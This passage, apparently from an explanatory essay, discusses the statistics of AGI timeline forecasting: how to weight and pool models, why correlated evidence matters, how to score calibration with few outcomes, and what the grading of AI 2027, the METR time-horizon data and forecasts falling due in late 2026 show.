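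The failures to develop AGI do little to correct the starting weights, which Davidson set by intuition. Every rule implied that AGI would probably take longer than 64 years, so none was badly wrong. Extending the simplified version to the end of 2026, with compute counted up to Grok 4, changes no weight by more than one percentage point.

As with a single rule, failed trials matter more when one of the candidates was very optimistic. Davidson also tried starting with equal weights on first-trial probabilities of 1/10, 1/100 and 1/1000, treating each calendar year as a trial. By 2020 the weights had shifted to 7%, 36% and 56%, and the chance of AGI by 2036 had fallen from 9.5% to 5.4%. Equal starting weights on 1/1000 and 1/10,000 shifted only to 49% and 51%.

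The result therefore still depends mostly on the forecaster's initial choices. Davidson's low-end inputs give a 1% probability of AGI by 2036 and 5% by 2100. They include a first-trial probability of 1/1000, no weight on compute and 20% weight on AGI being impossible. His high-end inputs give 18% and 35%, with a first-trial probability of 1/100, 40% of the weight on compute and a strong preference for the later start date. He considers both sets quite extreme because each combines several cautious or several aggressive choices.

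### Weighting other people's models

Epoch AI's *Previous work*, a 2023 review of published timelines, weighted whole models. Eight staff members judged how likely each model's assumptions and method were to be essentially accurate. On average, they gave 50% to biological anchors, 28% to Davidson's model, and 16% to a model based on past transitions between modes of economic production, such as the move from farming to industry. They split the remaining 6% between a model that counts research insights and the model of whole brain emulation. The combined median was 2089.

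The staff's weights varied widely, with one person giving biological anchors 14% and another giving them 83%. Applying those two people's full sets of weights to the published probabilities for 2050 gives 16% and 41%. The average weights give 29% (Epoch AI reports 27%, because it averaged smooth curves fitted to each forecast). Averaging the weights produces a single answer without reducing the staff's disagreement about the models.

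Epoch AI justifies averaging the models by saying that each starts from different assumptions, so the overall probability is the average of their probabilities, weighted by the chance that each model's assumptions hold. This is correct if exactly one set of assumptions holds. But the weights add up to 100%, which leaves nothing for the possibility that all five models are wrong. Some of the models also aren't alternatives to each other. Davidson meant his as a starting point for readers to update on evidence such as Cotra's report, and giving it a fixed 28% weight means that part of the forecast doesn't take that evidence into account.

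### Averaging probabilities or log-odds

Epoch AI used a different rule for judgment-based forecasts, such as Cotra's personal timeline and the community forecast on the prediction platform Metaculus. It averaged their log-odds, which is equivalent to taking the geometric mean of the odds.

Suppose one forecast gives AGI by some date a 50% chance and another gives it 1%. The average probability is 25.5%. Averaging the log-odds instead is equivalent to taking the geometric mean of the odds, 1 to 1 and 1 to 99, which is 1 to 9.95, or 9.1%. This method gives more influence to the forecast near zero because going from 50% to 1% takes a great deal of evidence.

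Averaging probabilities suits models whose forecasts depend on assumptions that may be false. If the higher forecast is 50% and its assumptions have a 50% chance of being right, the overall probability is at least 25%, however low the other model's forecast is. For judgments that already take everything into account, Epoch AI defends averaging log-odds, calling it forecasting best practice.

Another reason to average log-odds is that the result is the same whether forecasts are combined before or after a Bayesian update on the same evidence. Suppose both forecasters learn something that is three times as likely if AGI will arrive by the date as if it won't. Their forecasts rise from 50% and 1% to 75% and 2.9%. Averaging the new log-odds gives 23%, and so does updating the old combined forecast of 9.1%. Averaging the new probabilities gives 39%, whereas updating the old average of 25.5% gives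 51%. These last two figures agree only if the forecaster also gives more weight to the more optimistic forecast, under which the new evidence was more likely, as a hyperprior requires.

Averaging log-odds has a serious drawback when one model is certain. If AGI is impossible in one model, its odds there are zero, and giving that model any weight makes the combined forecast zero. Davidson's 10% on AGI being impossible therefore only works with averaged probabilities.

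In Epoch AI's review, the choice between the two rules has a fairly small effect. Using log-odds on the published figures for the five models would lower the chance by 2050 from 29% to 24% and leave the chance by 2100 at 51%. For the judgment-based forecasts, both rules give 57% by 2050. The median of those forecasts was 2045, which is 44 years earlier than the models' median, and almost all of that gap comes from the forecasts themselves rather than the choice of rule. Epoch AI nevertheless warns that the models' combined timeline is even more sensitive to the aggregation method than to the weights, and methods other than these two could well change it more.

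Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, compared ways of pooling the forecasts of 289 machine-learning researchers surveyed in 2019. They fitted a curve to each person's answers, and the median of the curves' parameters gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2060. Averaging the probabilities year by year gave almost the same date but a flatter curve, with more probability on very early and very late arrival. The pooling rule therefore matters less for the median date than for the chance of human-level AI within five years. The fitted curves assume that human-level AI will arrive eventually, which some respondents may not believe.

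### Adjusting a model by judgment

Forecasters at the AI Futures Project run its model with their own parameters, then adjust the output to account for what the model leaves out. The project uses no formula to combine the model with other evidence.

Lifland made a change of this kind in December 2025, when he moved his median for an automated coder, an AI that can replace a leading developer's entire coding staff, from late 2030 to mid-2032. He also moved his 90th percentile from 2062 to 2085. His main reason was the chance of unnoticed mistakes, and it drew on his experience with the group's earlier model. That model gave December 2028 for a superhuman coder, but he chose 2030 and thought that events had since favoured the later date. He adjusted less this time because the group had tested the new model more thoroughly.

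Kokotajlo kept his median and widened the range in both directions. He gave a 9% chance of drastic change by the end of 2026 and a 6% chance that AGI would still not exist in 2050. He was nervous about how heavily the model depends on METR's time-horizon trend, and he wanted to be cautious. But his intuition was that an automated coder was less than five years away, and he thought his intuition had served him well over the past decade. He also had private information that pointed to earlier dates.

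Factors missing from a model can also speed up AI progress. Lifland raised the chance of getting from an automated coder to superintelligence within three years from 43% to 60%, because his model leaves out the automation of chip design and production. In effect, he is mixing his model with a second one that he hasn't written down. Forecasters therefore have to judge both the direction and the size of any adjustment for model error.

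By spring, new evidence had moved the forecasts by about as much as these adjustments had. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved earlier by a similar amount. The project's next update reported slightly earlier dates still, and somewhat more confidence in them, because of better modelling and evidence. Lifland may still have been right to allow for errors, since the coder has not arrived and the model may still contain them.

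### Is agreement a form of confirmation?

Sarma and colleagues argue that the shift towards earlier dates is more credible because surveys, prediction markets and compute-based models all show it. They call these methods independent, but also say the field has few independent models and modellers.

The result of combining two models depends heavily on whether their evidence is independent. Suppose a forecaster starts with a 10% chance of AGI by some date, and one model's evidence justifies raising it to 50%, which multiplies the odds by nine. If a second model also gives 50% and uses entirely separate evidence of the same strength, the odds rise ninefold again and the chance becomes 90%. If the second model only uses the same evidence as the first, the chance stays at 50%. Averaging the two forecasts gives 50% in both cases, so it avoids counting shared evidence twice but gives too low a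 chance when the evidence is independent.

The models in this literature have borrowed a good deal from one another.

| Model | What it shares with earlier work | What it does differently |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's biological anchors (2020) | Moravec's comparison with the brain | Estimates the compute for training as well as for running |
| Davidson's compute count (2021) | Cotra's comparisons with a human lifetime and evolution, in some versions | Counts past growth in compute as failed trials |
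| Davidson's takeoff model (2023) | Cotra's method of setting the compute requirement | Lets AI speed up research |
| GATE (2025) | Cotra's method of setting the compute requirement | Calculates investment within an economic model |
| AI Futures Model (2025) | Effective compute, and feedback from AI to AI research | Sets the requirement from METR's time horizons |
| Kwa's model (2026) | The AI Futures Model's approach to compute after 2030, and guesses from earlier models | Leaves out time horizons |

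Six models with a correlation of 0.7 would count as only 1.3 independent ones under the rough formula for correlated observations given at the start. The 0.7 is illustrative, as nobody has measured the actual correlation.

Davidson's takeoff model, updated with recent data, and GATE both give dates fairly close to the AI Futures Model's, although they base their compute requirements on the brain rather than on time horizons. This agreement is mild evidence that neither requirement is far off, but it doesn't support the claim that enough effective compute will produce AGI, because that is an assumption all three models share.

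The AI Futures Project also extrapolated the revenue of the leading AI companies, which was about $20 billion in late 2025 and growing roughly fourfold a year. At that pace, it would reach $100 trillion, most of the world economy, around the end of 2031. Although this calculation uses no compute data, it isn't independent of compute-based forecasts, because revenue pays for chips and better models bring in revenue. A collapse in demand for AI would break both the revenue and compute trends.

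Judgment-based forecasts also share sources. Epoch AI's review included Cotra's personal timeline among them, although she had derived it from the same biological anchors that dominated the model-based average. It also listed Samotsvety and Metaculus separately, although Samotsvety's forecasters were chosen partly for their results on Metaculus. Samotsvety had recently moved to much earlier dates, largely because its members had come to trust inside-view models more, so their agreement with such models was partly a result of having read them.

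### What an expert panel adds

A panel of experts provides a prior that doesn't depend on any one model. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute reports a median of 2050 from its experts and 2047 from its superforecasters. The models' dates are mostly in the late 2020s and early 2030s, but many of the models don't forecast the same thing as the panel.

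| Forecast | What has to happen | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland, December 2025 | AI can replace a leading developer's coding staff | Mid-2032 |
| Kwa's model | AI automates 99% of AI research | 2032 |
| GATE, median parameters | AGI | 2034 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | AI outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |

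The panel's median date of 2050 is conditional on most panellists agreeing, before 2100, that AGI exists. The median expert gave that an 80% chance, so the panel's overall chance of AGI by 2050 is roughly half of that, or 40%, and its unconditional median is later than 2050. This correction doesn't apply to a model that assumes AGI will arrive eventually.

Lifland's forecasts help show how much of the remaining gap comes from the definition. He gives a 60% chance that superintelligence follows an automated coder within three years, and his superintelligence is well beyond the panel's AGI. Adding three years to his median gives about 2035, still 15 years before 2050. If he is right about the pace after an automated coder, the definition explains only a small part of the gap. The panellists may also disagree with him about that pace. Someone who thinks AI could write all of a company's code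 years before it could match good lawyers and managers would attribute much more of the gap to the definition. Measuring the definition's share properly would require asking the panel and the modellers to date the same milestones.

Experts also disagree when they all answer the same question. Sarma and colleagues report that in the institute's 2025 survey, a quarter of the experts gave at least an 81% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040, and another quarter gave at most 30%. The median doesn't show that spread, so a forecaster who uses a panel as a prior should also use the individual answers to set the prior's width.

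The wording effect described at the start also appeared in the 2019 survey. Zhang and colleagues found that researchers who gave years for fixed probabilities had timelines 57% shorter than those who gave probabilities for fixed years, so a median wait of 40 years under the second wording would be about 17 years under the first. In a regression that also included respondents' backgrounds, wording was the only significant predictor of timelines. A survey that uses both wordings can average out the effect, but that doesn't show which wording is closer to what the experts believe.

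Sarma and colleagues see no empirical basis for deciding how to weight AI researchers, who know the technology, against superforecasters, who know forecasting. The same goes for weighting a panel against an individual modeller. Kokotajlo's distribution gives AGI a 94% chance by 2050, and the panel's answers imply about 40%. With equal weights, averaging probabilities gives 67% and averaging log-odds gives 76%. With 80% of the weight on the panel, the two methods give 51% and 56%.

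## How can a range be tested against a few outcomes?

Nobody can fully test a range for the date of AGI until AGI arrives or the range has passed. Ranges for near-term quantities, such as next year's best benchmark score, are easier to test. The simplest measure is coverage, the share of outcomes that fall inside the stated ranges. But few AI forecasts have resolved so far, and Sarma and colleagues count this among the field's main weaknesses.

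### What five outcomes can show

If a forecaster's 80% ranges are well calibrated and the outcomes are independent, the chance that five out of five outcomes fall inside their ranges is 0.8⁵, or 33%. The table compares well-calibrated 80% ranges with overconfident ones that contain only 60% of outcomes.

| Outcomes inside, out of five | Ranges that cover 80% | Ranges that cover 60% |
|---|---|---|
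| 5 | 33% | 8% |
| 4 | 41% | 26% |
| 3 | 20% | 35% |
| 2 or fewer | 6% | 32% |

The sound forecaster is about four times as likely as the overconfident one to get a perfect score, so a perfect score is useful evidence of soundness but far from proof. Two or fewer hits would be a good reason to suspect overconfidence, but even the overconfident forecaster scores that low only a third of the time.

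Telling 80% coverage from 60% takes about 30 independent outcomes. If ranges are rejected when 20 or fewer of the 30 outcomes fall inside them, the test rejects 6% of the time when true coverage is 80% and 82% of the time when it is 60%.

Thirty scores from successive AI models would not be enough to test the ranges, because those scores aren't independent. A change such as the arrival of reasoning models raises scores on many benchmarks at once. If five outcomes shared a single forecast error, all five would fall inside well-calibrated 80% ranges 80% of the time and outside them the other 20%, so five hits would provide only as much evidence as one.

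Errors also persist from year to year. If compute follows a random walk, the errors in one-year and two-year forecasts made on the same day have a correlation of about 0.7, because both include the first year's shock. A forecaster can remove most of this overlap by issuing a new forecast each year and testing it only on the following year's growth.

### Scores that use the whole distribution

Coverage doesn't measure how far outside the range an outcome falls. A forecaster who knows nothing could also achieve 80% coverage by giving an extremely wide range four times out of five and an extremely narrow one the fifth time.

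Proper scoring rules prevent this, because forecasters get their best expected score by stating what they believe. One is the log score, the logarithm of the probability density that the forecast gave to the actual outcome. Another is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). If F(x) is the forecast probability that the outcome is at most x, and y is the actual outcome, then

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1[x ≥ y])² dx

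where 1[x ≥ y] equals 1 when x is at least y and 0 otherwise. The CRPS is in the same units as the forecast, and for a forecast of a single number it equals the size of the error.

The table shows scores for two invented forecasts of the size of a training run. Both are bell curves with the same median, but their standard deviations are 0.3 and 0.8 orders of magnitude. The sign of the log score is reversed so that lower is better in every column.

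| Distance from median (orders of magnitude) | Log score, narrow | Log score, wide | CRPS, narrow | CRPS, wide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −0.1 | 0.7 | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| 1 | 5.3 | 1.5 | 0.83 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 21.9 | 3.8 | 1.83 | 1.55 |

An outcome two orders of magnitude away falls outside both 80% ranges, so a coverage test counts it as a miss for both forecasts. The log score penalises the narrow forecast much more heavily. The difference in log scores also determines how much to change the weights on two models. For an outcome one order of magnitude away, the difference is 3.8, which multiplies the odds in favour of the wide forecast by about 44. The CRPS penalises large misses less heavily, so it is the better choice when one faulty measurement could otherwise decide the comparison.

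Because these scores use the size of each error, they need fewer outcomes. If errors follow a bell curve, detecting that 80% ranges cover only 60% of outcomes takes about 17 independent outcomes instead of 30.

### Checking a model against its own simulations

A forecaster can find some faults before any new outcome arrives by running a prior predictive check, which means simulating outcomes from the model before fitting it to data and judging whether they are believable. Laplace's rule fails this check for 1956 because it implies a 91% chance of AGI within ten years, and so does the range for 2030 that included a $6 trillion training run.

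In a posterior predictive check, the forecaster uses the fitted model to simulate many alternative histories and looks for ways the real one is unusual among them. For example, the largest training runs grew by an average of 0.69 orders of magnitude a year between AlexNet in 2012 and Grok 4 in 2025. Between AlphaGo Zero and GPT-3, they grew by only 0.18 orders of magnitude in three years, while the average rate implies 2.1. In a random walk with yearly noise of 0.3, growth that slow over three years happens in about one in 8,000 simulations. With noise of 1.0, it happens in about one in seven. A forecaster using 0.3 should therefore explain why AlphaGo Zero doesn't belong in the record, or use a larger figure.

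A model passes this kind of check too easily when it was fitted to the same data. A hindcast is stricter because it fits the model only to the earlier data and tests it on the later data.

### Hindcasts of agent benchmarks

Hindcasts of industrial technologies have thousands of forecasts to score, but in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, a study of AI agents, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) had only 38 language models and six benchmarks. They sorted the models into four groups by release date. They fitted each method to the earliest group and predicted the next, then added that group to the data and predicted the one after.

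The comparison covers six methods, each of which predicts benchmark scores from either training compute or release date. Some predict the score directly with an S-shaped curve. Others first predict a general measure of ability and then convert it into a score. That measure is either a model's Elo rating, which comes from people choosing between two models' answers, or a single number that summarises performance across many benchmarks. The table gives the typical error, in percentage points, for the best models of each period.

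| Intermediate measure | Starting from compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Elo rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Summary of benchmarks | 10.5 | 8.2 |

Forecasts based on release date were more accurate than those based on compute whenever the method used an intermediate measure. Pimpale and colleagues suggest that the date reflects better algorithms as well as larger training runs. But each test group contained few frontier models, and some test periods lasted only two months. The hindcast therefore gives little evidence about forecasts a year ahead. Picking the best of six methods on so few cases also makes that method look better than it is.

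They then used release date and Elo to forecast scores on agent benchmarks. For January 2026 they predicted a best score of 87% on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether agents can fix real software bugs. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) puts the best score at the end of 2025 at 81%. The forecast was 6 points too high, which is less than the hindcast's typical error of 9.5 points. At the pace the forecast implied, progress was about three months behind.

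This forecast was for agents with carefully tuned tools and prompts. Pimpale and colleagues also predicted 54% for agents with a simple set-up. To test that figure, someone would have to run the same simple set-up on a newer model, because scores on public leaderboards come from different set-ups and aren't comparable. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, scored about 33% with their set-up and 62% with the best public one.

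Their paper also gives a range for when the best score would reach 90%, with a central date of March 2026 and a 95% interval from October 2025 to September 2027. A best score of 81% at the end of 2025 rules out only the first three months of that interval. For RE-Bench, a test of machine-learning research, the interval for matching human experts runs from August 2025 to May 2033. A range that wide will probably contain the outcome, so containing it would be weak evidence of the method's skill.

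### Grading AI 2027

The AI Futures Project included dated predictions in its *AI 2027* scenario so that people could check them. In February 2026, the group graded the predictions for 2025 by comparing each quantity's actual pace with the pace the scenario predicted. Overall, the quantities moved at about 65% of the predicted pace.

The individual results varied widely. The scenario predicted that the best SWE-bench Verified score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, against a predicted $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion about four months late. METR's 80% time horizon moved at either 1.04 or 0.66 times the predicted pace. There are two figures because the graph published with the scenario contained an error, and the group scored both the intended curve and the published one.

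The total depends on how the grader averages. Seven of the 15 predictions concerned compute, so AI Futures Project averaged within categories before combining the category averages, and got results between 58% and 66%. Averaging all the predictions equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The group chose the less favorable figures because it considered compute less important than capability for judging the pace of progress.

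Six months later, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, put the pace at 70% to 90%. Kokotajlo uses about 75%, which would bring full automation of coding in mid-2027, while 60% would bring it in early 2028. The two grades aren't directly comparable, because the second leaves out older predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark forecasts and with them the SWE-bench miss. Dropping old predictions is reasonable for estimating the current pace, but part of the improvement may come from the change in what they counted.

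The graders disclosed this choice, but it illustrates the trouble with people grading their own forecasts. Their worst prediction was about public attention to AI, and they wrote that they might have chosen a better measure of it, because AI seemed much more prominent than their survey showed. They may well be right, but a forecaster who looks for a better measure only after a failure will get a better grade than the forecasts deserve.

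Self-grading can also make a score too low. The group found that AI's effect on the speed of AI research was far behind schedule. One of the graders explains in a comment on the blog Second Thoughts that this very low score came mostly from the group later lowering its estimate of how large the effect had been at publication, and less from slow growth since.

An outsider's grading can also be ambiguous, because the success rate depends on which predictions are counted. *AI 2027 Tracker* (2026) sorts 53 predictions into 27 that are confirmed, ahead or on track, 4 that are behind, 13 that are "emerging" and 9 that nobody can test yet. The success rate is 51% of all the predictions, 61% of the testable ones, or 87% of the testable ones if the emerging ones are left out.

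These grades compare reality with a single storyline, so they don't test a probability range. A pace of 65% could be a mild or a severe surprise, depending on how much probability the forecasters gave to slower progress. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the industry, has the same limitation. It has graded 69 of its own predictions from 2018 to 2025, with 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. That 48% hit rate would be excellent calibration if the predictions were made at 50% confidence, but poor if they were made at 80%.

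### Surveys and panels

A survey can collect many forecasts of the same outcome, but it doesn't provide more outcomes to test them against. Epoch AI's *How Well Did Forecasters Predict 2025 AI Progress* analyses AI Digest's 2025 survey, in which respondents predicted that the best SWE-bench Verified score would be 88% at the end of the year, 7 points above the actual 81%. Pimpale and colleagues and *AI 2027* also predicted scores that were too high on this benchmark. These three errors in the same direction, on closely related outcomes, are closer to one piece of evidence than to three.

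But the same respondents underestimated the combined revenue of the leading AI companies by about a factor of two. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel also forecast that AI systems would score 14% on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, and they reached 33%. In log-odds, that miss is about twice as large as the SWE-bench one.

These results don't support adjusting every forecast in one direction. They also compare only central forecasts with outcomes, but testing calibration would require each respondent's range for each question. If the institute published those ranges with the results, its panel could become the field's best source of coverage data, because many forecasters answer questions about many quantities.

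### Outcomes that give only a bound

Statisticians call an observation censored when it shows only that a quantity is above some value. For example, AGI hasn't arrived yet, so we know only that its arrival date is later than today. METR reported a 50% time horizon of "at least 16 hours" for Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, because its tasks don't measure longer horizons reliably.

A censored observation enters the likelihood as the probability of everything it allows. If f is a model's probability density and S(c) is the probability it gives to values above c, then for independent observations

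likelihood = f(y₁) × f(y₂) × … × S(c₁) × S(c₂) × …

with one f for each exact value and one S for each lower bound. Davidson's count of failed years works this way, since each year without AGI multiplies the likelihood by the probability of another failure.

The absence of transformative AI so far is weak evidence for choosing between forecasts that all gave it a high probability. The Direct Approach gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2025, and so a 90% chance of none. If another forecast gave a 2% chance of arrival by then, its odds relative to the Direct Approach rise by a factor of only 98 ÷ 90, or 1.09. The evidence will be stronger if transformative AI still doesn't exist at the Direct Approach's median date. The relative odds of a forecast that gave a 5% chance of arrival by that date would then rise by a factor of 95 ÷ 50, or 1.9.

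The time-horizon bound does slightly better. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about 5 hours, and METR tested an early version of Mythos Preview about four months after Opus 4.5's release. A 207-day doubling time predicts a horizon of 7.5 hours for that test, and an 89-day doubling time predicts 12.7 hours. If the error around each prediction is a bell curve with a standard deviation of one doubling, the observed result of at least 16 hours has a probability of 14% on the slow trend and 37% on the fast one. It therefore favours the fast trend by 2.7 to 1.

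Treating the bound as an exact reading of 16 hours would reduce the ratio to 1.7 to 1. Leaving the model out, as METR does when it fits its trend, discards the evidence. It also biases the slope downwards, because the excluded models are the ones that improved the most.

The same bound of "at least 16 hours" will soon be of little use for testing the trends. Starting from 16 hours in May 2026, even the 207-day trend predicts a horizon of 54 hours a year later. Under that trend, the chance of observing "at least 16 hours" would then be 96%, so the observation could hardly count against it. METR would need much longer tasks to test the trends further.

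### When measurement error swamps the test

An exact figure isn't much help if it is unreliable. METR's June 2026 estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol were 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on the analysis. Extending the trends from Opus 4.5 gives about 10 hours for that month on the 207-day trend and about 26 on the 89-day trend. The lowest estimate therefore supports the slowest trend, and the other two are well above the fastest trend's prediction.

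The estimates from 11 to 270 hours span 4.6 doublings. If that span is an 80% range, the measurement error has a standard deviation of 1.8 doublings. If the forecast has a standard deviation of one doubling, the combined variance is 1² + 1.8², or 4.2. Detecting a bias in the forecast would then take about four times as many outcomes as with perfect measurements.

Costa's audit of public evidence up to 12 August 2026 found little data for testing models that link compute to capability. Only seven of its 62 selected systems have both an estimate of training compute and a METR time horizon. The gaps differ between open and closed systems. All 35 open-weight systems, whose developers publish the trained model, have compute estimates but no METR horizon. Of the 27 closed systems, 26 have a horizon and 19 have no compute figure.

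METR also produced 52 of the 71 substantive measurements in the audit. Costa calculates that this concentration is equivalent to having fewer than two equally represented sources. An error in METR's tasks would affect most of the record and would be hard to detect from the other measurements.

Replacing a benchmark can also change the result of a test. Costa compared seven systems that METR measured on both its original task suite and the January 2026 version. A doubling on the old scale corresponded to about 1.2 doublings on the new one, with a 95% interval from 1.02 to 1.39. A forecast of five doublings on the old scale would therefore come true at about six doublings on the new one. Seven systems are too few to establish the conversion factor, and Costa estimates that detecting a 10% change of scale would take about 31.

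Testing a range first requires choosing which measure to use. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the technology writer Ramez Naam (November 2026), compares the forecasts with data on tasks inside AI companies. After Naam adjusted for ambiguous or impossible tasks, AI systems handled tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI with 80% reliability. Horizons inferred from a general capability index were 33 to 41 times longer, and those in the original *AI 2027* forecast were more than 100 times longer.

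Naam concludes that the forecasts badly exaggerate what AI can do in real work. Naam's evidence counts strongly against reading METR's horizon as the length of job an AI system can take over. It counts more weakly against the trend forecasts, because they predicted results on METR's scale, and Naam acknowledges that the *AI 2027* group had warned of a gap between those results and real work. Growth inside the companies is more relevant to whether the forecasts failed. OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied, although four months is a short test.

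### A surprise that changed the model

The AI Futures Project reached almost the opposite conclusion in the same month. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) interpreted this as a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI, five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%.

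An outcome with a 4% chance isn't conclusive by itself, because a group that tracks ten independent quantities has a 34% chance of seeing at least one outcome that unlikely. But this model's whole forecast depends on the effect of AI on AI research, so an error there is more serious than an error about revenue or public opinion.

The group then kept only the simulated histories that matched the estimate, much as the toy model discarded draws in which AGI should already exist. In the remaining simulations, the median arrival date is February 2027 for a superhuman AI researcher, a system so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the best human researchers without AI. When the group also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, the predicted dates moved later.

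Filtering on a single value gives it too much weight. METR said it wouldn't be surprised by a total acceleration anywhere from 1.3-fold to 3-fold. If AI is responsible for 80% of that on a logarithmic scale, the speed-up due to AI could be anywhere from 1.2-fold to 2.4-fold. A likelihood that allowed for this uncertainty would keep many slower simulations. The few per cent of simulations that survive the filter also come from the tail of the model, where its guessed parameters take unusual values and there is the least data on how they combine. Lifland and colleagues treat the filtered result as one input. They forecast that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, and they were still considering what was wrong with the August model.

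### Which predictions come due first?

Several dated predictions fall due around the turn of the year.

| Prediction | Due | Main difficulty in scoring it |
|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*: the leading AI company has annualised revenue of $55 billion and a valuation of $2.5 trillion | End of 2026 | Both depend on more than capability |
| *AI 2027*: AI makes AI software research 1.9 times as fast | End of 2026 | No agreed way to measure it |
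| *AI 2027* timelines model: 80% time horizon of about three working weeks | End of 2026 | Far beyond METR's reliable range |
| Pimpale and colleagues: 90% on the cybersecurity benchmark Cybench | December 2026 (95% range: April 2026 to April 2029) | The range is wide |
| Filtered AI Futures Model: even chance of a superhuman AI researcher | February 2027 | Outsiders may not be able to tell |

Revenue is the easiest to check, and according to the graders it was already ahead of the scenario. The Cybench prediction is also easy to check, but a score below 90% in December would still be well inside the range.

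The February date could provide a test whether or not a superhuman AI researcher exists by then. If none does, the odds favoring any model that gave that arrival almost no chance double relative to the filtered model. But the forecast assumes that companies don't deliberately slow down, so a long pause in development would invalidate the test.

*Hurtling Through 2026* (2026), a forum post, has a format that suits calibration better. In each of five areas, including video games, logistics and mathematics, it gives AI about an 80% chance of being able to do one task by the end of 2026 and about a 20% chance of being able to do a harder one. If these probabilities are right, AI should succeed at four of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones on average. If the tasks are also independent, there is a 6% chance that it succeeds at three or more of the harder ones, so that result would mean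 the probabilities were probably too low. The author used AI models to help score the tasks in August, so a human check of the final results would be worthwhile.

Another survey of Anthropic's staff would probably be the most informative early test of the models of AI-driven research. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead report that employees' average estimate of how much AI speeds up their coding rose from 1.25-fold to 4-fold in the seven months to April 2026. Their simple model assumes that the speed-up minus one grows exponentially. The table uses this model to project the speed-up forward from the April figure.

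| Doubling time of the speed-up minus one | Predicted answer in February 2027 |
|---|---|
| 2 months (the survey's own trend) | 97-fold |
| 3.5 months (adjusted for an unusually strong model) | 23-fold |
| 5 months (Kokotajlo's median) | 13-fold |

Employees may exaggerate the gain, and Kokotajlo's estimate of the speed-up in August was only 2-fold. But if they exaggerate by the same factor each time, the doubling time doesn't change. The predictions are far enough apart that even a rough survey could separate the slowest from the fastest, if Anthropic asks the same question in the same way each time and publishes the answers.
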